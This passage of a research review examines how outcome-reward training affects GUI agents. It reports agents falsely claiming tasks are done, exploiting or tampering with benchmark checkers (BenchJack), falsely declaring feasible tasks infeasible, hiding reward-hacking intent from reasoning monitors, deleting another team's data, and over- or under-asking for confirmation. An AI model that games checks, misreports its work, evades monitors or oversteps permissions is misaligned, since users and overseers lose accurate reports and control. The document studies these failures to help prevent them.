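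A critic can also catch false claims without operating the machine. The precision and recall reported for *OS-Themis* imply that its evidence reviewer led the judge to accept about 57% fewer failed attempts as successes, though it also made the judge miss more true successes. *SmartSnap* instead rewards the agent for presenting proof that it completed the task.

### Teaching an agent to stop

A developer can also train the stop action directly. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* did this to fix the opposite error, in which the agent continues after the task is done. On the copy of Fiverr, the researchers collected screens where the order was complete and the right action was `done()`, which the untrained agent never chose.

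Their method combines two signals. A reward term, based on GRPO, lowers the probability of harmful actions such as a second order. An imitation term trains the agent to copy the action that a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, recommends. The researchers tested the terms together and separately on 34 screens from new attempts:

| Training | Rate of choosing `done()` | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
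| None | 0% | – |
| Reward term only | 0% | 3 |
| Imitation term only | 100% | 3 |
| Both | 97% | 5 |

The reward term failed because it can only strengthen actions that the agent already tries, and the agent never tried `done()`. It did steer the agent away from the harmful second click, but the agent scrolled and clicked elsewhere instead. Likewise, rewarding honest admissions of failure would not teach them to an agent that never makes any, so the developer would first have to show it examples.

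The 97% is also less reliable than the small spread between the five runs suggests. The 24 runs used to measure run-to-run variation averaged 79%. The better stopping also didn't lead to more completed orders. In a test of whole tasks, the trained and untrained agents each succeeded in two of five attempts. The untrained agent's failures were all unfinished checkouts, which a better stop action can't fix.

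More importantly for false claims, stopping was the right action on all 34 test screens, so an agent that always chose `done()` would have scored 100%. The test shows that the agent learned to stop, but not that it can tell whether a task is finished.

After training on only eight examples to keep it from carrying on once a task was complete, the agent began to choose `done()` on some screens where the task was incomplete. This is probably because the screens just before and just after the end of an order look much alike, and the examples that taught the agent to stop came only from completed orders, so copying the stop action was easier than learning what distinguishes the two screens. Examples of nearly complete tasks, with the correct next action, might teach the difference.

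### Completion gates

The researchers' solution was a *completion gate*. Training makes the stop action, `done()`, available to the agent. When the agent chooses it, a second model takes the instruction and the current screen as input, and the attempt ends only if this model classifies the task as complete.

A gate is useful only if it rarely approves unfinished work. The researchers tested four models on 14 screens of incomplete tasks, and none approved any of them. With so few screens, that result is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 19%. The models did less well on the two screens of completed tasks. Claude recognized both, GPT-4o and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model recognized one each, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model recognized neither. A gate using the smallest model could keep an agent working after it had finished, which is the error the training was meant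 to fix. The researchers report that the gate corrected the timing of the stops but give no rate for it.

Han and colleagues tested a gate on a much larger scale. In VLAA-GUI, the agent first turns the instruction into one to three conditions that it can observe on the screen. It checks them at every step and may propose to stop only when all of them hold. In a separate call, the same model then rereads the original instruction and looks for visible evidence that the task is done, including confirmation that the agent has saved or sent its work.

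In one task, the agent had to make the slide numbers in a presentation red. It changed one master slide and declared the task done. The gate rejected the claim because the number was still gray and the file unsaved. The agent looked up instructions, found a second master slide and changed that too, but again did not save the file. The gate rejected the second claim and accepted the third, which the agent made after pressing Ctrl+S.

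Over all 361 tasks the gate helped less than this example suggests:

| Model and step limit | False claims without the gate | False claims with the gate | Success without the gate | Success with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, 100 steps | 105 | 91 | 68.8% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 100 steps | 102 | 100 | 67.3% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 50 steps | 97 | 72 | 66.0% | 63.1% |

With 100 steps, more than 86% of failures for both models still ended in a false claim that the task was done. One reason may be that the same model makes and reviews the claim, so it can repeat its misreading. It also relies on screenshots and the record of actions, so it can't detect when a file looks right on the screen but is wrong on disk.

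Under a tighter step limit, the gate prevented many more false claims by Gemini 3 Flash but lowered its success rate. At a limit of 15 steps, the model made 28 false claims instead of 63, but its success rate fell by about 11 points because the extra checking used up steps it needed for the task. A user who prefers an unfinished task to a false report might accept that trade, but the agent would score lower on a benchmark that counts only successes. Sonnet 4.6, which needs fewer steps per task, improved on both measures. At each of the three limits, the gate prevented 10 to 14 of its false claims and raised its success rate by 2.5 to 2.9 points.

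On a subset of 60 tasks, adding the gate to a basic version of the agent also raised the average number of actions from 16.8 to 27.3 and roughly tripled the number of model calls, while the success rate rose by about two points.

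## Shortcuts that satisfy the checker

A checker that inspects the machine can catch an agent that falsely claims to have saved a file, but it may miss one that produces exactly what the checker tests for without completing the task. Auditors have found ways to exploit the checkers in many agent benchmarks, including OSWorld. But there are few published examples of GUI agents learning such exploits during training, and the clearest cases involve agents that work through a terminal.

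### When a shortcut becomes an exploit

OSWorld's checking programs pass any run that reaches the right final state, whatever method the agent used. Many unexpected methods are harmless. To identify the ones that aren't, it helps to ask whether the user would accept the result after seeing how the agent produced it.

One OSWorld task asks the agent to fill the blank cells of a spreadsheet with the values above them. An agent could do this with a short Python script instead of using the menus. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the benchmark, estimates that a terminal alone is enough for about 15% of the tasks and that scripts could replace much of the clicking in another 30%. Most users would accept the script because they only wanted the cells filled. They might object if it also removed a chart, or if the agent installed software without asking. Epoch AI saw models download spreadsheet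 packages even when their setup included no tool for running code.

A researcher who wants to measure how well an agent handles a GUI may object to the script even if the user doesn't, because the benchmark is then measuring something else. The agent has still done the user's task.

Writing the expected output by hand is harder to classify. If the user only wants to know the total of a column, the agent can add up the numbers and type the answer. If the user wants a total that updates when the numbers change, a typed value is wrong, but a checker that compares only cell values would accept it. Epoch AI notes that a model could also, in principle, find OSWorld's expected results online and download them, though it knows of no such case. The downloaded file might be perfect, but this method can't work on a user's private spreadsheet.

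Declaring a task infeasible is another hard case. About 8% of OSWorld's tasks are impossible by design, usually because the application lacks the requested feature, and the agent scores by declaring them infeasible. A false declaration doesn't lower its score on a task it would have failed anyway. Suppose an agent solves 80% of the feasible tasks and gets stuck on everything else. Out of 100 tasks, that leaves about 18 feasible ones and all eight impossible ones. If it declares all 26 infeasible, its score rises from about 74 to 82, the same as if it had recognized only the eight impossible tasks. But it has also told the user 18 times that something can't be done when it can. The user would accept the declaration from an agent that had looked for the feature and found it missing, but not from one that was guessing.

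The test also depends on knowing what the user meant. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was told that it was being evaluated on its ability to play chess. The model used a chess engine in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final output. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. When the prompt defined "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, the model used the engine in none of five games. With so few games, a model that used the engine 45% of the time would still produce that result about one time in 20. Under either reading of the first prompt, a user who doesn't know about the engine can't judge whether the result is acceptable.

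### Errors in OSWorld's tasks

One Epoch AI researcher inspected every OSWorld task, and another checked a random sample. They estimate that about 10% of the tasks have serious errors, a rate they consider normal for AI benchmarks. The benchmark's developers keep revising it, so they may have fixed some of these errors since then.

Some checkers are too lax. In one task, a spreadsheet is open at 260% zoom and the agent is told to zoom out a little. The checker tests only whether the zoom level has fallen, so an unreadable 10% passes. An agent that lands on 10% by accident gets the same reward as one that chooses 150%, so the reward does not favor the more useful setting.

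Agents can also learn unwanted habits from checkers that are too strict. In another task, the user wants to see rental cars available from the 10th to the 11th of the next month. The checker also requires the pick-up and drop-off times to be 12 PM, which isn't in the instruction. An agent trained on this task could learn to set the time to noon whether or not the user wants it.

In a third task, the reference answer of 24.93 is wrong; Epoch AI calculated 25.27. Training on this task can therefore reward only attempts that make the same mistake.

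### What an automated auditor found

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to score well on benchmarks without attempting the tasks. Their tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to audit a benchmark's source code. The agent works out how scoring works, searches for eight types of flaw, then writes and runs an exploit. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official scoring process and may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal test.

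BenchJack audited ten benchmarks and reported 219 distinct flaws. On nine of the ten, its exploits achieved near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. The last column shows how many benchmarks had each type as a main flaw. Some benchmarks had two main flaws.

| Type of flaw | What goes wrong | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the checker share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect the scoring | 4 |
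| Trusting untrusted output | The checker relies on results that the agent can alter | 4 |
| Answers within reach | The agent can read the reference solution | 2 |
| Running the agent's input | The checker executes something that the agent wrote | 2 |
| Weak string matching | An answer passes because it contains the right word or number somewhere | 1 |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The checker tests something easier than the task | 1 |
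| Instructions to the judge | Text in the agent's answer changes a model judge's verdict | 0 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task doesn't require | 0 |

Two of the benchmarks test GUI agents. OSWorld's main flaw was that its scoring relied on output the agent can influence. WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of websites, had weak string matching and reference answers that the agent could access.

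Most of the 219 flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. A flaw in one task, like the zoom check, barely changes an agent's overall score, but one that affects every task is much more serious and easier for the agent to learn to exploit.

The BenchJack team then had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones when it audited the repaired versions. One round of repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. Up to three rounds brought the share below 10% on all four, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena. The other benchmarks had basic design flaws that patching the code couldn't fix, such as running the agent and the checker in the same process.

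A result of zero means that BenchJack could no longer build a working exploit, but another auditor might. Claude Code ran both the audits and the repairs, so they may share blind spots. Groups that train on an older copy of OSWorld don't benefit from the repairs.

### Why an agent might never find the opening

BenchJack reads the benchmark's code and has instructions to look for exploits. A GUI agent in training sees screenshots and tries to do the task, so it must find an exploit by chance before training can reinforce it.

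An agent is more likely to find a rare exploit in a run with more attempts. Sun and colleagues estimated the cost of their judges for a modest run of 51,200 attempts. In a run of that size, an exploit that occurs once in 10,000 attempts would appear about five times, while one that occurs once in a million would have only a 5% chance of appearing.

An exploit that appears only once can still matter if the task is hard. In a group of 16 attempts where 15 fail and one succeeds through an exploit, GRPO gives the exploit an advantage of +3.87. If 11 of the other attempts succeed legitimately, the exploit's advantage is only +0.58, the same as for each legitimate success. An agent is therefore most likely to learn exploits on tasks that it can't yet do properly and where the exploit works.

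An agent's tools also affect how likely it is to exploit the checker. An agent that can only click and type has to open a terminal or file manager before it can tamper with the files a checker reads, while an agent that runs code can reach them in one step. A model may also have learned from its training text how programs usually score tasks, which makes it much more likely to find some exploits than if it acted at random.

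### What trained agents have done

ByteDance's inspection of rewards during the training of UI-TARS-2 found no substantial signs of reward hacking. The largest open set of training tasks with program checkers gives similar, though indirect, evidence. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-GYM*, describe 32,112 such tasks in 16 desktop applications and 94 imitations of web applications. They trained two Qwen3.5 models on about a third of the tasks and tested them on benchmarks with separately written checkers:

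| Model | OSWorld-Verified before | OSWorld-Verified after | WebArena before | WebArena after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion parameters | 54.5% | 62.1% | 40.8% | 44.5% |
| 397 billion parameters | 62.2% | 72.6% | 54.0% | 56.0% |

As with UI-TARS-2, CUA-Gym's gains on separately scored benchmarks are good evidence that exploits didn't dominate training. CUA-Gym also reports that reward didn't decouple from success in its runs, as it often does when an agent finds an exploit. Neither result rules out occasional exploits, since reward and success would both rise even if, for example, one rewarded attempt in 20 used an exploit. The researchers acknowledge that some reward hacking may remain possible, and they ran their largest experiments only once.

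False positives can disrupt training even when nobody has described an exploit. CUA-Gym cites an earlier project, ZeroGUI, in which training became unstable because a model judge accepted failed attempts.

The CUA-Gym agents learned a different kind of shortcut, which was to issue more actions per turn. The smaller model went from about one action per turn at the start of reinforcement learning to between 1.4 and 1.9 by the end, and its trajectories became 33% to 45% shorter at the same level of performance. Nobody had designed the reward to encourage this, and the researchers attribute it to the step limit, since an attempt that runs out of steps fails.

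Most users would accept this shortcut. Opening the File menu and choosing Export, then PDF, is the same work whether or not the agent looks at the screen after each click. Batching actions this way removes chances to notice an error, but when the researchers read the trained model's attempts, they found that it didn't batch actions whose results needed a visual check, such as those that open unpredictable dialog boxes.

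The nearest comparison outside GUIs is *TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which trained agents to work in a terminal and rewarded only outcomes. One model generated the tasks and another, GPT 5.6 Sol, reviewed the checkers. It judged that 76.4% of the tasks had checkers too weak to enforce a correct solution and that 10.9% revealed the answer in the starting files. GPT 5.6 Sol then repaired the faulty tasks where it could, and the researchers dropped the rest. The rates are a model's judgments, but they suggest how weak automatically generated checkers can be before review.

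Training on the resulting 13,565 tasks raised a 9-billion-parameter model's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 20.5% to 29.6%. The number of steps per attempt stayed at about 25 to 30 on these tasks but fell or collapsed on some other training sets. Ivison and colleagues take the collapse as a sign that those tasks were easier. A widespread exploit could also cause it by letting the agent finish early, so a sudden drop in steps is a good reason to read some of the attempts. The gain on Terminal-Bench doesn't prove that the model completed the tasks honestly, since BenchJack's exploit succeeded on almost all of the tasks in the version it audited.

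Researchers have reported many exploits by agents that write code, in addition to the gap between DeepSeek's two sibling models in the Reward Hacking Benchmark. The BenchJack team cites IQuest-Coder-V1, which copied fixes from the projects' histories to get about a quarter of its correct answers on a set of bug-fixing tasks. The team also cites a finding by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet engaged in reward hacking in more than 30% of its evaluation runs. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

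These agents had direct access to files and commands. Most of the evidence comes from finished models, so it doesn't show when they acquired the behavior. The evidence still makes the lack of reported GUI exploits less reassuring, because many newer GUI agents can also run code.

### Current rates of cheating

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the most recent comparison of finished models. It reports how often 20 models cheat when they work as agents on ordinary tasks, measured as the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

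| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences between models mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which includes the rate for Claude Fable 5.2 and almost reaches the rates for the two OpenAI models. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance.

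Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than exploiting the checker. According to Faisal, it includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent must free up space in storage shared by several teams. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A checker that measured only free space would have passed this attempt, but the user would probably not accept it.

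These rates compare finished models, so they don't show what reinforcement learning contributed, even where two models from one company differ as much as Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon. The file-deletion scenario also isn't specific to GUIs, so a model's rate could be higher or lower when it uses one.

Exploits can be hard to measure because human reviewers and model judges can both miss them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds exploits into terminal tasks in a form that a program can detect. It also tests whether warnings in the prompt prevent cheating, including exploits that the warnings don't cover. This is a harder test than Hoang's chess prompt, which addressed the specific shortcut the model had been taking.

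The same method would work for GUI agents. Researchers could leave a finished copy of a spreadsheet in a folder that the agent has no reason to open, and record whether it copies the file. Repeating the test on checkpoints from one training run would show whether the agent became more likely to take such shortcuts.

### Writing the checker without seeing the solution

A checker can be weak because its author knows too much about the solution. If one coding agent writes both the checker and a script that completes the spreadsheet task, the checker tends to test for the script's steps instead of testing that B7 contains 450 in the saved file.

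CUA-Gym therefore divides the work between two coding agents. The first prepares two virtual machines, one in the starting state and one with the task completed. The second writes the checker from the task description. It can query the state of both machines but can't see the first agent's scripts or working files. The checker must give 0 to the starting state and 1 to the completed one. An automatic scan also rejects checkers with known weaknesses, such as awarding points merely because a file exists. CUA-Gym drops the task if the two agents don't meet these conditions within five rounds.

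Tasks that pass the first stage go through two filters. First, a panel of models votes on each task, based partly on how easy the checker would be to exploit. This removed about 3,100 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempts each remaining task several times, and a model judge scores the attempts from the final screenshot. If the judge's scores differ too much from the checker's, the checker goes back for revision. This second filter removed another 1,278 tasks, mostly because they were unsolvable or too easy. Together, the filters rejected about 12% of the tasks they received.

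The separation prevents one mistake, but the conditions test the checker on only two states, untouched and correct. An exploit produces an incorrect state that the checker accepts. For example, a program that accepts 450 anywhere in the spreadsheet would meet both conditions, because it would give 0 to the original file and 1 to the correct one. The test attempts could reveal this flaw if Claude sometimes typed the number into the wrong cell and the judge noticed. They are less likely to reveal a flaw that only a deliberate exploit would reach. Before training starts, an adversarial auditor such as BenchJack could search for incorrect states that the checker accepts.

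Even a perfect comparison of final states can miss destructive actions along the way. CUA-Gym notes that its checkers can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive series of actions that ends in the same state. An agent that deleted the user's spreadsheet and rebuilt it with the right contents would get full reward.

### Penalizing what the model admits

Another possible remedy is to read the agent's reasoning and penalize attempts in which it describes taking a shortcut. The trouble is that the agent can avoid the penalty by leaving out the description. Suppose a shortcut always earns 1, honest attempts succeed half the time, and a monitor subtracts 0.8 when the reasoning mentions the shortcut:

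| Behavior | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 1 | 0.2 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | 1 |

The penalty makes honest work more rewarding than an admitted shortcut, but an unmentioned shortcut still earns the most reward. Training will therefore probably reduce admissions more than it reduces shortcuts.

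In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks and penalized it when a monitor found signs of reward hacking in its written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept reward hacking. The researchers therefore advise against applying strong training pressure to a model's reasoning.

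A developer of GUI agents could create the same pressure without adding an explicit penalty, because many model judges rely on the agent's text. If a judge rejects an attempt because the agent wrote that it had worked around the task, but accepts the same actions without that sentence, training rewards the agent for not mentioning the workaround. Judging from the machine's state and a record of the agent's actions avoids this, and keeps the agent's reasoning useful for finding exploits.

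## Pausing for the user's confirmation

An agent can complete a task without exploiting the checker and still do something the user would have wanted to approve first. Outcome rewards could make agents ask for confirmation less often, but for GUI agents this is still a prediction. OpenAI has published confirmation rates for at least ten models, but only for finished models that it had also trained to ask for confirmation.

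### Four reasons to stop during a purchase

Suppose a user tells an agent to reorder their running shoes. The agent might have to stop at several moments, for different reasons:

| Moment | What the agent lacks | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| The order history shows two pairs of running shoes | Information about which pair the user meant | Clarifying question |
| The shop asks for a password | A login that the user should enter in person | Handover of control |
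| One more click will place the order and charge the user's card | Approval for this action | Confirmation request |
| The user adds that the agent should pay with a stolen card | Nothing that the user could supply | Refusal |

When an agent asks for confirmation, it has already determined its next action and is able to carry it out. For a shoe purchase, a useful request names the shoes, size, price and delivery address, so that the user can spot a mistake. The agent also has to wait for the answer and stop if the answer is no.

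Agents don't always have a separate action for each kind of pause. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* describes two pause actions for vivo's phone agent. With `clarify`, the agent asks a question and continues once the user answers. With `call_user`, it stops at the critical screen, hands over control and gives the user the information needed to decide. The agent should use `call_user` before a payment or a deletion, so approval and handover happen together. Login pages can also lead to `call_user`, so the total number of these calls could rise even if the agent consults the user less often before payments.

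### Which actions need approval

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) classifies the actions of Operator, a web-browsing agent, by how much they could harm the user or other people and how easily someone could reverse them. Searching for shoes needs no approval, but buying them costs money, and returning the wrong pair takes time. Sending an email affects another person, and the user usually can't take it back.

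OpenAI tested a version of Operator without safeguards on 100 typical tasks and found 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe: the agent sent an email to the wrong person, twice wrongly removed labels from many emails, ordered the wrong food, and set a medication reminder for the wrong date.

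The reminder shows that the type of action isn't enough to determine the risk. Most calendar entries are easy to correct, but someone who relies on this one could miss a dose before noticing the error.

OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but doesn't explain how it got this figure. In a separate evaluation, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. If it also asked before 92% of its mistakes, users would have had to catch about 98% of those to reduce the risk by 90%.

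Users can also give approval in advance. If the user has told the agent to order a particular pair for up to $100 without checking back, asking for confirmation adds little.

### What the OSWorld prompt rules out

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the announcement of the model behind Operator, includes a sample OSWorld task in which the agent has to download lecture slides. In the prompt, the user gives the agent full authority to act and adds, "I won't be watching so please don't ask for confirmation." OpenAI also says in the announcement that it trained the model to ask before submitting an order or sending an email.

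The model solved 38.1% of OSWorld's tasks, but under this prompt it couldn't earn credit for asking for confirmation. Proceeding without asking isn't misbehavior either, because the user has already given permission. OSWorld scores obtained this way therefore don't measure whether an agent pauses when it should.

The prompt is also evidence only about how OpenAI tested the model. OpenAI doesn't disclose whether it used similar wording during reinforcement learning, or whether anyone answered the model's questions. Those details could determine what happens to the habit of asking:

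| Training condition | Likely effect on confirmation requests |
|---|---|
| The user forbids them in the prompt | The agent learns to go ahead under such prompts, and might also do so for users who never gave permission |
| Nobody answers | A request stalls the attempt and loses the reward |
| A simulated user approves everything | Asking doesn't change the result, so the habit can drift |
| A simulated user catches mistakes | Asking raises the success rate, so training favors it |
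| The checker fails any purchase without approval | Training favors asking before every purchase |

Asking the user, like checking steps, helps less as the agent improves. If an agent picks the wrong shoes in 10% of attempts and the simulated user catches every mistake, asking raises the success rate by 10 percentage points. Once such errors fall to 1%, the gain is only one point.

### How BlueLM-GUI learns when to ask

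BlueLM-GUI learns to produce `clarify` and `call_user` during an early stage of training on several million samples. It then learns when to involve the user and when to go ahead alone through imitation training on trajectories that experts have checked.

The reward in the next stage, reinforcement learning, has no separate term for asking the user to confirm. The developers instead rely on the KL penalty, partly to protect the safety boundaries that the agent learned through imitation. The penalty may be too weak to preserve a habit that lowers reward, and its contribution is unknown because the developers don't report a run without it.

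A separate system on the training phones also blocks actions that involve money, private data or prohibited content, so an agent that skips the confirmation request still can't complete a payment. This removes part of the incentive to skip it. But the reward includes partial credit for sub-goals, so the agent might still get credit for the steps that led to the blocked payment.

vivo's own benchmark, MobileGUI-VBench, does give credit for pausing. Close to 40% of its 150 tasks require the agent to consult the user at some point. An agent that passes a decision involving money or private data without using `call_user` fails the task, even if it appears to have done everything else correctly.

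| Agent | AndroidWorld | MobileGUI-VBench |
|---|---|---|
| BlueLM-GUI | 84.9% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 85.3% | 64.2% |
| PhoneBuddy | 83.2% | 39.0% |

The three agents score almost equally on AndroidWorld but very differently on MobileGUI-VBench, which suggests that an agent can be good at ordinary tasks without knowing when to involve the user. However, the size of the gap is hard to interpret because MobileGUI-VBench also tests refusals and tasks in which one part depends on the result of another. In addition, vivo chose some of the scenarios from its own models' failures, so it may have trained BlueLM-GUI to handle similar cases.

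On an easier version of this benchmark, BlueLM-GUI's score rose from 74.9% to 82.0% with reinforcement learning. That version also includes tasks on which the agent should consult the user, but the developers report only the total score, so success on these tasks may have fallen. For example, if they made up 20% of the benchmark, success on them could have dropped from 75% to 60% while success on the rest rose from 75% to 87.5%, and the total would still have been 82%.

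### Confirmation rates at OpenAI

OpenAI measures *confirmation recall*, the share of cases requiring confirmation in which the model asks for it. The first evaluation had 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. In an addendum about an o3-based version of Operator, OpenAI (2025) reported results on the same evaluation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) give rates for later models.

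| Model | Confirmation recall overall | On financial transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, based on GPT-4o | 92% | not given |
| Operator, based on o3 | 94% | 100% |
| ChatGPT agent | 91% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 94% | 100% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 91% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 94% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 98% |

Differences of two or three percentage points in these confirmation rates mean little. With 607 tasks, the rise from 92% to 94% between the two Operator models is about 1.4 times its standard error. When OpenAI later compared both models with ChatGPT agent, it reported their rates as 90.8% and 92.1%. It also noted that ChatGPT agent's true rate was higher than the measured 91%, because many of the apparent failures were evaluation errors.

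Overall recall therefore stayed roughly constant from January 2025 to July 2026, while the models became much more capable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 as asking for less guidance than earlier models, yet its recall was the same as GPT-5.4's. An agent can evidently work more independently and still ask before consequential actions.

These rates don't show the effect of outcome rewards alone, because OpenAI also trained the models to ask for confirmation. For the o3 version of Operator, it added fine-tuning data on when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse. OpenAI doesn't report what the rates were before this training or how they changed during reinforcement learning.

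For the newer models, OpenAI also puts its confirmation policy in the system message, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. This lets developers change the policy without retraining the model, but it also means that recall measures how well the model follows a policy it has just read. A model that had stopped asking for confirmation unless instructed to could still score well.

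The habit may also be weaker in other kinds of work. On coding tasks, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, for example by taking actions the user hadn't asked for, though this remained rare.

Even with high recall, an agent that takes many consequential actions may take some without asking. If each case is independent, an agent with 94% recall has a 46% chance of taking at least one of ten such actions without asking. At 98% recall, the chance is 18%.

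Recall also doesn't count unnecessary confirmation requests, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. OpenAI found such requests from GPT-5.1 Thinking in ordinary ChatGPT use and tracks them in its tests of that use, but its computer-use evaluations don't include a rate for them.

### Rewarding the request itself

A developer can make the reward depend on whether the agent asks for confirmation. Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) did this in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* for agents that call software tools through text instead of operating a GUI. They sorted users' requests into benign, sensitive and malicious. For a benign request, the agent earns the reward only if it calls the tool without asking. To earn it for a sensitive request, the agent has to ask for approval and then follow the answer.

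The simulated user says yes or no at random. An agent that asks for confirmation but goes ahead whatever the answer loses the reward about half the time, so it has to follow the answer to earn the reward reliably.

The researchers trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. They also tested the models on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which measures how accurately a model calls tools, and on its BFCL-Live version.

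| Model | Sensitive requests handled correctly | BFCL | BFCL-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B before training | 0% | 95.3% | 75.2% |
| 7B after training | 98.9% | 84.3% | 54.7% |
| 14B before training | 0% | 95.5% | 74.8% |
| 14B after training | 99.7% | 68.5% | 32.2% |

Reinforcement learning can teach an agent to ask for confirmation when the reward depends on asking. But the drop in tool-calling accuracy on BFCL is large, especially for the 14B model. Sha and colleagues emphasize their own test of harmless requests, on which both models improved, the larger one from 75.0% to 92.5%. That test may resemble the training tasks more closely than BFCL does.

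The results don't show how much of the loss on BFCL came from unnecessary requests for approval. One example suggests the agents might ask too often. An administrator tells the agent to delete the temporary files in a particular folder, and the agent asks for permission first. Some users would want a chance to reconsider before a permanent deletion, while others would feel they had already given permission.

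The same reward would be harder to apply to a GUI agent. A text command such as `delete_directory` names the action, but a click at the same coordinates might open a photo on one screen and place an order on another. The checker would have to identify which clicks were consequential. On a copy of a shopping site, it could record when an order went through and whether the user had approved it beforehand.

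### When fewer pauses are better

If reinforcement learning makes an agent more accurate, it may be right to ask less often. Let q be the probability that the agent is about to make a mistake, L the cost of that mistake and c the cost of interrupting the user. If the user would catch the mistake, asking is worthwhile when

q × L > c

Suppose an interruption costs the user the equivalent of $0.50 and returning the wrong shoes costs $20. The agent should then ask for confirmation if its chance of error is above 2.5%. If training reduces that chance from 5% to 1%, it can stop asking. But for a bank transfer in which a mistake would cost $5,000, it should ask whenever the chance of error is above 0.01%. Some users will also want to make certain decisions themselves, however accurate the agent is.

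*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studied the related question of how often a user should check an agent's progress on a long task. Its method schedules checks by weighing the time a check takes against the time needed to find an error later and redo the work. In an experiment comparing this method with a single check at the end, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game.

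Intermediate checks cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. They shortened tasks by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early and by 2% when it made it in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Every run in the time comparison contained an error, but at the accuracy Zhou and colleagues assumed for their agents, about a third of runs would have none. In those runs, intermediate checks only add time. At 91% accuracy per step, for example, an agent completes a 12-step task without error 32% of the time. At 99%, it does so 89% of the time, which makes frequent checks much harder to justify.

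These were checks of whether the work was correct so far, not requests to approve an irreversible action. The method also counts only time, so it can't be used to decide whether an agent should ask before spending money or deleting a file. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could require a check before high-stakes actions, no matter how accurate the agent is.

*SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) addresses that kind of decision with a separate guard model, which reviews each action an agent proposes and chooses whether to execute it, ask the user or refuse. The paper defines two error rates for the choice between executing and asking. The *over-ask rate* is the share of actions the guard should execute but asks about, and the *under-ask rate* is the share it should ask about but executes.

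| Model used as the guard | Over-ask rate | Under-ask rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.3% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.7% | 57.8% |

DeepSeek-V3 rarely interrupts the user unnecessarily, but it would carry out more than half of the actions that need approval without asking for it. A low number of requests is therefore evidence of good judgment only if the under-ask rate is also low. Asking too often also reduces safety. Chen and colleagues point out that people who constantly see routine alerts learn to approve the important ones without reading them.

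Safety Sentry had an advantage in this comparison because it was the only model fine-tuned on examples labeled under the same rules as the test. On an email service that it hadn't seen in training, its over-ask rate rose to 16.5% and its under-ask rate to 7.7%. On the same service, Claude Opus 4.7 asked for unnecessary confirmation less often (11.5%) but missed more of the actions that needed approval (20.5%). The tests used tool calls with named actions, not clicks on a screen.

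A developer can adjust the balance without retraining the guard by changing how confident the guard must be before it executes an action. The guard can also account for a user's stated preferences, so it asks a cautious user about a change that another user has approved in advance.

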